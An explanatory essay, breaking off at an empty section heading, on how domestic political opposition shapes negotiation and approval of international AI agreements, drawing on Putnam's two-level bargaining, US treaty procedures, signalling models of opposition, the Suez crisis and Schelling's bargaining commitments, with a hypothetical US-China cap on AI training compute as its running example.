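# How domestic political opposition affects negotiation of international AI agreements

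## How international agreements are negotiated and approved

When a government negotiates with a foreign power over artificial intelligence (AI), its political opponents at home have to decide how to respond. For example, a US president might negotiate with China over a limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The draft would cap the computing power that companies in either country may use to train a new system, and would let each country's inspectors visit the other's data centres. If leaders of the other party heard about the draft and disliked parts of it, they could denounce the talks, publish a list of conditions, tell the president privately which clauses they cannot support, or say nothing until there is a text to vote on. The Chinese delegation would see any public criticism or conditions in the American press.

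Real diplomacy has not got this far, but the United States and China held AI talks in 2026 and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Here, "the opposition" means everyone outside the negotiating government who can criticise, block, amend or later undo an agreement, plus dissenters in the government's own party. "Restraint" means holding back public criticism during the talks. The opposition can still give private advice and vote against the final agreement. Advocates of restraint believe that it gets the country better terms. The contrary view, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, is that a visible risk of rejection at home wins concessions abroad. To judge between these views, one needs to know what the negotiators are comparing, whose consent they need,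 and what an opposition can do.

### Bargaining at two tables

Each side in a negotiation compares an offer with its no-deal outcome, which is what it expects to happen if the talks fail. One American senator may expect US companies to stay ahead without a deal. Another may expect a race in which both sides cut corners on safety. These senators can agree on what every clause of a draft means and still vote differently. The acceptable range is the set of deals that everyone whose consent is needed prefers to no deal, and the final agreement could be any of them.

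In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes a national leader negotiating at two tables. Other governments sit at the foreign table, while legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic one. A concession that makes sense at the first table may be ruinous at the second. Putnam separates the bargaining between governments from the decision at home about whether to accept the result, but he acknowledges that this order is artificial, because negotiators consider what will be approved at home throughout the bargaining. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that would win approval there in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes-or-no because both countries must approve the same text, so an amendment in one country reopens the talks.

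As a hypothetical example, possible deals could be scored from 0, the best for China, to 100, the best for the United States. If the US Senate would approve anything from 40 upwards and the Chinese leadership anything up to 70, the acceptable range is 40 to 70. If enough senators insist on tougher inspections, the American minimum might rise to 55, which would rule out the acceptable deals that were worst for the United States. If the senators push the minimum to 75, no deal is acceptable to both countries. Putnam draws the same three cases for two countries with directly opposed interests. The two countries' interests in an AI agreement would not be entirely opposed, since both lose from a serious accident, but they would still have to divide the burdens.

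The minimum terms that people at home will accept depend on what would happen without a deal. Putnam's rule is that the less people stand to lose from failure, the fewer deals they will accept, so much of the domestic argument over an agreement is about the consequences of not having one. When people at home want the same things from the foreign side, they split mainly into hawks, who will risk a breakdown in talks to get more, and doves, who will accept less.

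Opponents of an agreement sometimes object for opposite reasons. Some Americans rejected the Versailles Treaty of 1919 because it was too harsh on the defeated powers, others because it was too lenient. An AI agreement could easily face a similar split, with one group calling it soft on China and another calling it hard on American companies. Putnam shows with a small calculation that such a division can make agreement easier. Suppose 45 percent of those voting would accept deal A but not deal B, another 45 percent would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Then either deal would pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept A but not B, only A could pass.

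Putnam's main historical case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States agreed to end price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to pursue growth of 7 percent. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding but could not persuade its colleagues to adopt it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end. Putnam concludes that the governments would very probably not have changed course without the summit, though he concedes that this is hard to establish. He expects foreign pressure to change minds at home less often in political and military negotiations than in economic ones, and less often between countries that are not close. Bonn was an economic negotiation among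 allies, so it is probably a poor guide to talks between the United States and China.

A leader can sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved or carried out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A foreign government has to allow for that risk before it offers anything, but it may judge the risk badly. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, and Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing that also found governments poor at reading each other's internal divisions. Foreign negotiators may therefore misread what an opposition means by its conduct.

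### Who has to approve

In the United States, the opposition's formal power depends on the agreement's legal form. In *International Law and Agreements*, Mulligan (2023) explains these forms to members of Congress.

A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can stop one even if the other 66 support it. The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. If senators want to change the text itself, the foreign party has to agree. In 1795 the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty without objection.

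Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by passing ordinary legislation in both houses, before the negotiations, after them, or at both stages. The North American Free Trade Agreement and the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons both took this form. A party that controls either house can block such an agreement, but 34 senators, who are enough to block a treaty, cannot block it on their own.

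The president can make a sole executive agreement under the constitutional powers of the office, without a vote in Congress. One example is the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Scholars estimate that executive agreements of all types, including those that Congress has authorised, make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements.

Governments can also make a non-binding political commitment, such as the Helsinki Accords that 35 countries signed in 1975. Such a commitment creates no legal obligation, though breaking it may still hurt a government politically. The executive branch claims the power to make these commitments without Congress, and Congress has long disputed how far that power goes. A later president can drop one without anyone's approval.

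Presidents have a good deal of freedom to choose among these forms. The preference of Congress is only one of eight factors that State Department officials weigh. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide, calling the choice of form a political question.

Arms control agreements are more restricted. A US statute published on the government's govinfo site forbids officials to use existing legislation to commit the country to limits on its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The president needs a treaty or a new act of Congress to do that. The US Justice Department has advised that Congress can even authorise a president to substantially change the country's obligations under an earlier arms control treaty. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons looks like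 a limit on armaments, but a cap on commercial training runs is much less clearly one, so a president who wanted to avoid a vote on such a cap could at least argue that the statute doesn't apply.

Elsewhere, the rules mostly give legislators fewer ways to oppose an agreement. In the United Kingdom, the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, ministers can override an objection from the House of Lords by publishing their reasons, but a House of Commons vote against the treaty starts a new 21-day period once ministers have responded to it. The Commons could in principle repeat this indefinitely but has never done so, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*, and memoranda of understanding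 are exempt from the procedure.

In the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, concludes international agreements. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires the European Parliament's consent for many of them. A government's consent may depend on domestic politics. In Putnam's example from the 1980s, a farm trade agreement with the United States needed the support of every member government, and a coalition government might in turn need the support of each of its parties.

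In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. In October 2025, for example, it approved agreements on criminal justice with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia (Global Times, 2025). No opposition party can campaign against a treaty there, but the leadership may still have to satisfy other domestic groups. Putnam points out that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. In a country without competitive elections, the groups whose support leaders need can include an army, a ministry or a group of large companies.

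### What the opposition can do without a vote

Even if the president signed the cap on training runs as a political commitment, without submitting it to Congress, American inspectors would need funding that Congress controls. Lower courts have held that an international agreement cannot by itself draw money from the Treasury. The president would also need legal authority over the companies, and a non-binding commitment does not change existing law. If current statutes do not let the government cap training runs, Congress would have to pass a new one.

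Congress can also give itself a role in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes laws that require the executive to submit an agreement's text and then wait. Some of these laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a disapproval, while others require Congress to approve it first. Other statutes set negotiating objectives, require officials to certify compliance, or make an authorisation expire unless Congress renews it. Congress can be involved even when a deal is described as non-binding. In 2015 it passed a law on the nuclear talks with Iran that covered any commitment, legally binding or not, and since September 2023 the executive has had to report significant non-binding arrangements to congressional leaders. Arrangements made under defence or intelligence authorities are exempt, and this exemption might well apply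 to part of an AI agreement.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that Congress may not dictate the time, scope or objectives of negotiations, though it may offer a faster vote to a president who follows its wishes. One appeals court agreed and refused to enforce a law that ordered the Secretary of State to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress has kept passing such laws, and presidents have sometimes objected to them and sometimes signed them without comment.

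Most of these tools require a majority. An opposition that controls neither house needs votes from the president's party to pass a statute or cut a budget, and it does not choose which hearings the committees hold. Its members can still question officials at those hearings, speak in public, and promise to leave the agreement if they win the next election.

Publicity alone can end negotiations before any legislature votes. Putnam mentions the secret exchange of arms for hostages that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted in the 1980s. Those negotiations collapsed once the public learned of them.

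### Five kinds of conduct

People who argue about whether an opposition should "criticise the talks" are often talking about different behaviour. It helps to separate these:

- Silence. The opposition makes no public comment on the negotiations until there is a text, and keeps its vote open.
- Private advice. It tells the negotiators in closed briefings or letters what it could support and what it could not.
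- Public conditions. It says openly what an agreement must contain, for instance on-site inspection of data centres, and accepts that the government should be negotiating.
- Attack on the talks as such. It argues that the government should not be negotiating with this rival, or on this subject, whatever the terms.
- Legislated limits. It gets its demands into law, through a funding ban, a compulsory review period or a prohibition on some particular concession.

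Restraint covers silence and private advice. The line from 0 to 100 shows how setting public conditions differs from attacking the talks. Senators who announce that they will vote for any deal above 55 tell China what it must offer to get their votes. If they instead reject any deal, China has no reason to improve its offer for their sake. The boundary can blur in practice, because a politician who wants the talks to fail can demand something that no rival government would grant. A legislated limit is harder to withdraw than a speech. This may make it more believable abroad, but it is a drawback if the limit turns out to rule out a deal worth having.

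### Four measures of success

An opposition's conduct might affect whether governments reach a deal, how good its terms are, whether the parties keep it, and whether it reduces the danger it was meant to reduce. Evidence about one of these outcomes is often weak evidence about the others, and one can improve while another gets worse.

When the senators raise their minimum from 40 to 55, they improve the terms of any deal that follows but make a deal less likely. A president who avoids the Senate by signing a political commitment may get an acceptable deal sooner, only for a successor to abandon it two years later. The governments at Bonn reached a deal and carried out almost all of it, but economists have since disputed whether the policies were wise. With AI, the difference between complying with an agreement and reducing the danger could be especially large. Both countries might fully comply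 with a cap on computing power while their companies found ways to train equally dangerous systems below it. If both governments also relaxed other precautions because they had signed the agreement, the world would be less safe than if the talks had failed.

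## The argument that holding back criticism improves the terms

In May 1957 the Marquess of Salisbury, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that practically every Labour speech during the previous year's Suez crisis had weakened Britain in the eyes of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* (2004), which studies whether an opposition's words can have such an effect, opens with this complaint. Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) takes a more general version from Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*. Wright held that democracies bargain at a disadvantage because, unlike autocracies, they cannot hide their internal divisions.

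Applied to the negotiation of an agreement, the argument for restraint has five steps:

1. The foreign government follows what the opposition says.
2. It takes criticism as a sign that the legislature will reject the deal or a later government will drop it, or else that the leader is in trouble at home and desperate for a deal.
3. It therefore offers less, or waits.
4. If the opposition kept quiet, the foreign government would not have this sign.
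5. The better terms are worth more than the public scrutiny that the country gives up.

The conclusion depends on all five. Most of the theory and evidence about them comes from research on military crises, in which one government threatens force and another decides whether to give way. None of the models below is about treaty offers, and only part of the reasoning applies to such offers.

Governments behave as if rival states were listening to their domestic opponents. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the Truman administration repeatedly sent Under-Secretary of State Lovett to Thomas Dewey's advisers to make sure that Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, endorsed its policy. Dewey held no office that could commit the United States to anything, so it isn't obvious why Soviet leaders should have cared what he said. One explanation comes from signalling models, which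 are mathematical models in which one player tries to infer what another knows from how that other player acts.

### Why support from an opponent is informative

Suppose one state threatens war unless another hands over some territory. The target would rather give way than fight, but it would resist if it knew the threat was a bluff. It cannot observe how willing the challenger is to fight, and the challenger has good reason to exaggerate. The target will therefore sometimes resist a genuine threat, and the two states will fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

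*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) adds an opposition party to the challenger's side. The government and the opposition each declare publicly whether they support using force. The rival updates its beliefs based on both declarations, then chooses what to do. Voters later judge the two parties by the result.

Levy and Mabe explain the incentives behind the model in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (2004). The opposition wants to win office, knows as much as the government about how a war would go, and has no power to stop one. If it expects a popular victory, it supports the government's threat of war so that the government can't take all the credit. If it expects a damaging failure, it publicly opposes the war to win votes afterwards. Because the rival understands these motives, it takes the opposition's support as a sign that the government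 has good political reasons to carry out the threat, and is more inclined to give way. If the opposition dissents, the rival infers that the government is probably bluffing.

Schultz derives two effects from this. The confirming effect is that a threat carries more weight when the opposition freely backs it. The restraining effect is that a government is less likely to bluff when it expects the opposition to expose the bluff. In the model, both effects make war less likely than if only the government spoke.

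A foreign listener learns a lot from the opposition's support, because the party could have gained by withholding it, and almost nothing from a government spokesman's praise for the same policy.

The same inference works when the rival wants to know whether an agreement will last. Suppose China gives a draft agreement with the United States a 50 percent chance of lasting, and knows from experience that the American opposition supports 80 percent of the deals that last and 20 percent of those that fail. Out of 100 such drafts, the opposition would support 40 of the 50 that would last and 10 of the 50 that would fail. Since 40 of the 50 drafts with opposition support would last, that support raises China's estimate to 80 percent. By the same arithmetic, criticism lowers it to 20 percent.

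Suppose instead that custom requires the opposition to stay silent during any negotiation. China then can't infer from that silence whether a deal will last, so its estimate stays at 50 percent. The custom keeps the estimate from falling to 20 percent for a weak deal, but also keeps it from rising to 80 percent for a strong one. China's average confidence across all the drafts is the same with or without the custom.

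Silence can be informative if the opposition is free to criticize. If a party keeps quiet about deals it considers sound and attacks those it considers doomed, China learns as much from its silence as it would from an endorsement. But this only works if the party attacks some deals, which the advocates of restraint want it to stop doing.

### When words that cost nothing are believable

Schultz assumes in his model that the opposition's declaration has influence. Ramsay asks where that influence comes from, since an opposition has no troops to move and anyone can make a speech.

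In Ramsay's model, leaders differ in how costly a war would be if they ran it. The leader and the opposition know this cost, but the rival and the voters do not. The opposition either endorses the leader or declines to. The rival then offers a share of the disputed prize, the leader accepts the offer or fights, and an election follows. A leader with a low cost of war is more willing to reject a small offer, so the rival offers more to a leader it believes has a low cost.

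If only voters could hear the opposition, it would criticize every leader, and if only the rival could hear, it would praise every leader to extract a larger offer. In either case, the listener would learn nothing. When both are listening, endorsing the leader brings a better settlement abroad but loses the opposition votes at home, while refusing to endorse wins votes but worsens the settlement. An opposition that cares enough about both will endorse only the leaders who would lose little by fighting, which makes its message believable.

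In one of Ramsay's numerical examples, the home country would win a war with a probability of 20 percent, and the opposition cares equally about the prize and about office. The rival offers 32.9 percent of the prize to a leader with the opposition's endorsement and 17.9 percent to a leader without it. Endorsing the leader lowers the opposition's chance of winning office, because the leader's chance of re-election is 83.5 percent with the endorsement and 4.6 percent without it. The opposition endorses only about 18 percent of leaders.

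Ramsay also works out what the rival would offer if the opposition's words carried no information. That offer lies between the other two, as China's 50 percent lies between 20 and 80. So the model supports the claim that an opposition's criticism can worsen its country's terms, but it equally supports the claim that its silence can. Ramsay finds that even the smallest of the three offers is larger than what a comparable leader without elections would get. Elected leaders hold out for more because voters learn something about them from the settlements they accept. On this reasoning, Wright was wrong that open politics leaves a democracy worse off overall.

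The opposition's message is believable only if it cares about both winning office and the country's share. An opposition that cared almost entirely about office would always criticise, and one that cared almost entirely about the country's share would always endorse, so the rival would learn nothing from either response. A strict custom that parties don't oppose each other on foreign policy would have the same effect. The opposition also needs voters to hear its message, which limits what it can do in private. If its leaders told Chinese diplomats in confidence that they would honour an agreement, the diplomats would have reason to discount the promise, because making it would not lose those leaders any support among American voters.

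### Reasons for a rival to discount the message

*Crisis bargaining, domestic opposition, and tragic wars* (Arena 2015) reaches a less reassuring result by letting the opposition's position affect which terms the government will accept. In its model, the opposition calls for peace or war, the rival proposes terms, and the government accepts them or fights. Voters hold the government more responsible for the outcome if the government went against the opposition's advice.

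Suppose everyone involved expects a war to go badly for the democracy. If the opposition calls for peace, a government that fights anyway will take most of the blame for the defeat, and the rival can exploit this by proposing harsh terms. An opposition that cares about the national interest will therefore call for war whether or not the country has much will to fight, so the rival learns nothing about that will from the opposition's position.

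In Arena's model, the opposition hides its doubts to avoid undercutting the government. This improves the terms, because the government needs a better offer before it can accept, but the rival may prefer a short war to making that offer. Arena concludes that the opposition's concern for the national interest can bring about wars that a call for peace would have prevented, and uses the American war in Vietnam as an illustration. The model is some of the best theoretical support for holding back doubts for someone who cares only about the terms of whatever deal emerges, but it is much less attractive to anyone who also cares whether there is a deal.

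Levy and Mabe raise a simpler difficulty, which is that the opposition may not know what the government knows. In 1982 the Israeli government wanted a large-scale invasion of Lebanon. Leaders of the opposition Labor party blocked that plan but gave qualified support to a smaller operation reaching 25 miles into the country. Four days later the government sent its forces past the 25-mile line towards Beirut. Labor's support was no evidence of the government's intentions, because the government had deceived Labor about them. An opposition that suspects deception may also make the opposite mistake and condemn a policy that would have worked.

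Levy and Mabe add that oppositions sometimes resist wars they expect to be popular. American Republicans opposed war with France in 1798 partly because they feared that the governing Federalists would use it to suppress dissent. The Federalists opposed war with Britain in 1812 for similar partisan reasons. A foreign government that took either party's dissent as a forecast of military failure would have misread it. Similarly, if one American party attacks an agreement mainly to deny a president a success before an election, its criticism gives a rival little evidence that the agreement won't last.

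Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, drop the assumption that the opposition can only talk. In their model, the opposition controls some political resources and uses them to shape government policy for partisan ends, so it can limit what the government does as well as reveal what the government intends. Their case study is the same crisis of 1798. President John Adams had written a declaration of war but, according to Levy and Mabe, never submitted it to Congress because he feared the opposition could defeat it.

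In treaty-making, the opposition normally has this kind of power. If 34 American senators, enough to block ratification, say they dislike a draft treaty, China can see that the treaty is in danger without considering the senators' electoral incentives. Their criticism therefore carries more weight than it would in Schultz's model. Silence is also less useful, because China can count the opposition's seats whether or not its members speak.

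### What happened when democracies made threats

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, looked for a test to separate two views of democracy. On one view, war does more political damage to democratic leaders, so targets should doubt their threats and resist more often. On the other, elections, open debate and a free press make bluffing harder, so targets should find democracies' threats more believable and resist less often. Both views can explain why democracies rarely fight one another, and only the target's reaction distinguishes them.

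Schultz used records of 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980 and counted a target as resisting if it responded with a threat, display or use of force. The analysis controlled for whether the states were major powers, whether they shared a border or an alliance, and what the initiator demanded. Targets resisted democratic initiators about a quarter less often. In a typical dispute between two minor powers, the estimated chance of resistance was 43 percent when the initiator was not a democracy and 34 percent when it was. That is about the same difference as between a threat from a minor power and one from a major power.

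The result depends on excluding disputes from the two world wars. When the analysis includes them, the estimated difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. Democracies may also choose targets that are likely to back down. When Schultz accounted for each target country's general tendency to resist, the estimated effect fell by about 30 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Schultz concedes that other kinds of selection could still explain the finding.

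The test compares types of government and does not record what the opposition said in any dispute, so it cannot show that criticism weakens a threat or that silence strengthens one. Its result does count against Wright, because countries that allow criticism met less resistance. They should have met more if the freedom to criticise were a serious handicap in bargaining.

Schultz's 2001 book examines the conduct of oppositions more directly, using 56 cases in which a state tried to deter an attack on a country it wanted to protect. Democratic defenders succeeded more often than others, especially when all the major opposition parties supported the threat. This fits what the relevant chapter, *Credibility confirmed* (Schultz, 2001), predicts when the government's competitors endorse a threat. But it is evidence for the value of open support, whereas advocates of restraint ask the opposition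 to say nothing.

The book also estimates the restraining effect, using data on about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. A state that becomes a democracy is a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force. Schultz then examines four British cases: the confrontation with the Boers in South Africa in 1899, the German remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936, Suez in 1956, and Rhodesia's move to independence in 1965. In each, ministers expected opposition dissent to make it hard to threaten force convincingly. Schultz also finds evidence that the rival governments followed British politics and took the opposition's stance as a sign that Britain would struggle to carry out or sustain a threat. All four cases come from one country and involve threats of force, but they are fairly good evidence for the first steps of the argument, that foreign governments watch the opposition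 and draw conclusions from it.

### Suez, 1956

Ramsay tells the Suez story in the most detail. Nasser nationalised the company that ran the canal, which carried two thirds of Europe's oil supplies from the Gulf. Most people in Britain thought the seizure illegal and wanted some response, but more of them favoured United Nations mediation or joint operation of the canal than military action. By the end of August, support for military action had largely disappeared outside the Conservative Party. Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, attacked the government's preparations to use force and Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Labour had a strong pacifist wing and also saw a chance to bring down the government.

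Egypt made use of the dissent. Cairo Radio rebroadcast Labour speeches, and Egyptian delegates repeatedly quoted Gaitskell in the UN General Assembly. In September the former US secretary of state Dean Acheson told the *Washington Post* that Nasser "could obviously no longer regard the use of force as a practical possibility", since both Labour and the American government had come out against it. Ramsay reports that Nasser became more relaxed and more entrenched. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, cited the split in British opinion to justify a largely anti-British policy, and American officials admitted privately that a united Britain would have made this policy much harder to defend. By April 1957 the canal was open again, and Egypt was its sole owner and collected the tolls.

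This appears to bear out Salisbury's complaint. A foreign government watched the opposition, concluded that the threat was weak, held firm and got nearly everything it wanted. Ramsay does not claim that Labour caused the British failure, only that the dissent changed what Egypt and the United States could feasibly do.

Even that may be hard to attribute to Labour's speeches specifically. Acheson cited American opposition alongside Labour's. Nasser was also receiving reports from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that Eden's health was failing and that the British government was being heavily criticised at home. British opinion was also public knowledge. A Gallup poll found that only 37 percent of voters favoured using force, and the share who thought the government was handling the crisis well fell from 43.5 percent in early August to 25 percent in mid-September. Even if Gaitskell had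 said nothing after the first week, Nasser could still have learned of the opposition in Britain from the polls, the newspapers and the CIA.

Foreign governments also misunderstood the criticism they heard. If Nasser did think that force was no longer practical, he was wrong, because Britain and France later occupied part of the canal zone. Gaitskell had never accepted the nationalisation. When Dulles told him that the British public did not support the government's policies, Gaitskell himself disputed this, and he later said that the Americans had underestimated how firmly the British felt. Labour had meant to say that Britain had been wronged but should not invade, and people abroad seem to have heard mostly that it should not invade.

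If Labour had held back its criticism, Eden might have got a better settlement, or he might have gone further into a war that most voters did not want. Labour wanted to stop the use of force, and its criticism was a reasonable way to try. The episode is evidence that dissent can weaken a government's bargaining position, but it does not show whether the country would have been better off without the dissent.

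### Do voters punish leaders more when the opposition objects?

A leader's threats are also more believable if voters will punish the leader for not carrying them out. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, meaning how much worse a leader fares at home by making a public threat and then backing down than by never making it. Voters could have good reason to impose one. *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2019) works out which rule for keeping or removing leaders would serve citizens best, and in its model citizens always punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down. But *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) shows that audience costs give leaders no incentive to reveal what they know if the two states must avoid war no matter what.

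Schultz's model implies that a president faces a larger penalty for backing down if the opposition did not support the threat. Trager and Vavreck tested this experimentally in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011). Just after the 2006 congressional elections, they gave 10,400 Americans a short story in which a foreign army masses on the border of a smaller neighbour and eventually invades. In some versions the president stays out from the beginning, and in others the president promises to act and then does nothing. The experiment also randomly varied the president's party and whether the opposition in Congress supported the president or sharply criticised the decision.

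Of those who read that the president had stayed out, 40 percent approved. Approval was 25 percent if the president had first said that the United States would not tolerate the invasion, and 16 percent if the president had promised that the US military would protect the smaller country. The audience cost was 15 or 24 points, depending on how specific the promise was. The opposition's stance did not measurably change these costs. Its support or criticism also had no overall effect on approval, in this experiment or in a second one with 2,500 people in 2008.

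The opposition did matter when it acted against its reputation. Approval of a Democratic president who stayed out of someone else's war was 9 points higher when Republicans in Congress supported the decision than when they criticized it. For a Republican president who stayed out, support from Democrats raised approval by only 2 points. Voters think of Republicans as the more hawkish party, so they learn more from Republican support for a peaceful choice. A Democratic president who signs an agreement with a rival would probably benefit from Republican support for much the same reason, although signing an agreement is not the same as staying out of a war.

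Respondents in these experiments never read about an opposition that said nothing, so the results cannot show the effect of silence. They do suggest that when a hawkish party keeps quiet about a dove's agreement, it withholds an endorsement that would have helped the agreement at home.

### From threats of force to treaty offers

Several parts of this reasoning also apply to an agreement. A foreign government can learn from a party that has something to gain by dissenting, and it learns more from support that party chooses to give than from support that custom requires. The opposition must also have mixed reasons for speaking, or the foreign government will ignore it.

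Criticism may not affect the terms of an AI agreement in the same way, because its effect depends on what the critics say. In the crisis models, war is the no-deal outcome, and a rival offers less once it learns that the government would rather avoid war. At Suez, Labour argued that Britain should not fight. The closest equivalent in AI negotiations would be an opposition that demanded a deal on almost any terms, or denounced the export controls the government was using to put pressure on China. China would learn that the American government had a poor alternative to a deal, and could offer less.

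By contrast, when hawkish senators call a draft too soft and say the country would do fine without it, they suggest that the American side cannot accept anything worse. Schelling thought this could win concessions. Even if it doesn't, Schultz's and Ramsay's reasoning does not imply that such criticism leads the other side to offer less. Their models support restraint by doves better than restraint by hawks, though calls for restraint during arms talks are usually aimed at hawks.

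For hawks, the argument has to rest on the other danger, that the rival will decide the deal is doomed. This is a real possibility when critics oppose any talks, or warn that the next president could revoke a resulting deal, as Republican senators did in a 2015 letter to Iran's leaders.

How much the rival then holds back depends on how much it would lose by making a concession. Suppose that China would immediately lose 10 units by letting American inspectors into its data centres, whether or not the agreement lasted, and that the agreement would bring China 30 units if it lasted and nothing if it did not. If the opposition stays quiet, the agreement has a 50 percent chance of lasting, so China's expected benefit is 15 units and the concession is worth making. If criticism lowers the chance to 20 percent, the expected benefit is only 6 units, and China refuses.

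But suppose that a lasting agreement is worth only 15 units to China. If the agreement has a 50 percent chance of lasting, the expected benefit is 7.5, so China refuses even if nobody in Washington criticises the deal. At 80 percent it is 12, and China agrees. Here only open support from the opposition gets the inspectors in, and a custom of silence rules out that support. Silence therefore protects concessions that the rival was already prepared to make, but it doesn't help when the rival starts out sceptical that the United States will keep its word.

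The idea that criticism makes a leader look desperate is harder to assess. A president under attack at home may badly want a foreign success and settle for less. But if critics say the president is weak, signing a poor deal becomes more dangerous, and the president may hold out for longer. The closest evidence is from Suez, where Nasser learned of Eden's personal difficulties at least partly from American intelligence reports, which he would have received even if Eden's opposition had stayed quiet.

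Silence is also hard to maintain. Levy and Mabe point out that an opposition is often several groups with different grievances, and any one of them can speak to a reporter. If most of a party agrees to hold back, a foreign government may pay more attention to the few who don't, assuming they are saying what the others think.

### The scrutiny that silence gives up

Even if restraint did improve the terms of a particular deal, it would have drawbacks that are easy to miss during the talks. In Schultz's model, the opposition has some of its most useful effects before anyone has criticised anything, because a government that expects exposure avoids bluffs it could not sustain. Similarly, a government that expects hostile questions about inspection has a reason to settle the inspection clauses properly. If the opposition has promised to stay quiet until there is a text, that pressure is weaker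 while negotiators are writing it.

The opposition can offer some of its criticism as private advice, without the foreign government hearing it. But that advice is only as good as the information the government chooses to share. Israel's government consulted Labor leaders in 1982, yet the operation they supported was quite different from the one the government had in mind. If a government misdescribes a draft agreement, outside experts and reporters may be the ones to notice, and they are more likely to look if someone is criticizing it in public.

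Nobody has measured this loss against the gain from better terms. Restraint looks most worthwhile when the talks are short, the opposition has seen the actual text, and a full public debate will follow before anything takes effect. If the president intends to sign a political commitment that takes effect at once without a vote, critics who stay silent during the talks may miss their only chance to change the agreement.

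## The argument that the risk of rejection at home wins concessions

The case for visible opposition comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became part of the 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling argued that a negotiator can do better with less freedom to make concessions.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than it is worth to them, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

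In international talks, a legislature can serve the same purpose as the bet. If the president is free to sign anything, foreign governments may hold out because they believe the United States would rather give way than end the talks. But if a law fixes the American position, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change the law, they have to accept that position or go without a deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, and they have extended it to cases where legislators have to approve the agreement.

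### What the constraint needs

The constraint has to be real, which for a treaty means that enough senators would vote no to defeat it. The foreign side also has to see and understand the constraint. Otherwise the negotiator gives up flexibility without winning concessions.

The constraint also has to be hard to lift before the talks end. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would collect nothing if the buyer kept to $16,000, so it would have good reason to accept. A foreign government could similarly go directly to a few senators and offer something their states want.

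The president may also be able to remove the constraint. If China believes the president could sign a cap on training runs as a political commitment, without a vote, warnings about the Senate won't be very persuasive. Congress also now meets in most months of the year, so the president can usually ask it to change a law.

Schelling thought that negotiators can commit themselves more firmly to a principle than to a number. A threat by senators to reject any deal without on-site inspection would be more believable than a threat to reject nine inspections a year but accept ten. But principles need interpreting, and the other side can push for an interpretation that suits it. China might argue that cameras in a data centre count as on-site inspection. If American voters can't tell whether their senators have given way, the senators lose less by doing so, which makes their commitment less useful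 in bargaining.

### How much a legislature can gain

In another example on the same line from 0 to 100, the president would accept anything from 30 upwards, and China would concede up to 80. If the two governments split the gains evenly, they settle at 55.

Now suppose that the president also needs the approval of a legislature:

- If the legislature insists on at least 50, nothing changes, because the governments would have agreed on 55 anyway.
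- If it insists on 65, the deal moves to 65, which China still prefers to no deal.
- If it insists on 85, there is no deal, and both governments lose gains that were within reach.

A tougher legislature therefore helps its government's negotiators only if the least it will accept is more than they would otherwise have won, but still within what the foreign side will concede.

The country may gain less from a deal at 65 than the extra 10 points suggest. Suppose the senators insist on 65 because they think the country would do just as well with no deal. If they are right, the extra 10 points only make the agreement as good as having none. If they are wrong, and the president's figure of 30 is the better estimate, the country has gained 10 points, but it risked losing a deal that was already worth 25 points more than failure. Senators who are too optimistic about doing without a deal can be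 very useful to a negotiator, but they are also the most likely to block an agreement worth having.

Legislators usually have to take a position before they know how far the other side will go. Suppose China's limit might be 60 instead of 80. The even split would then be 45, and a legislature that insisted on 65 would prevent that deal, so the country would lose 15 points by the president's estimate. If the limit is 80, insisting on 65 gains 10 points. On average, insisting leaves the country better off only if the chance that China can go to 80 is above 60 percent. Schelling warned that a negotiator may end up with an immovable position that the other side cannot meet.

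### When the foreign side has to guess

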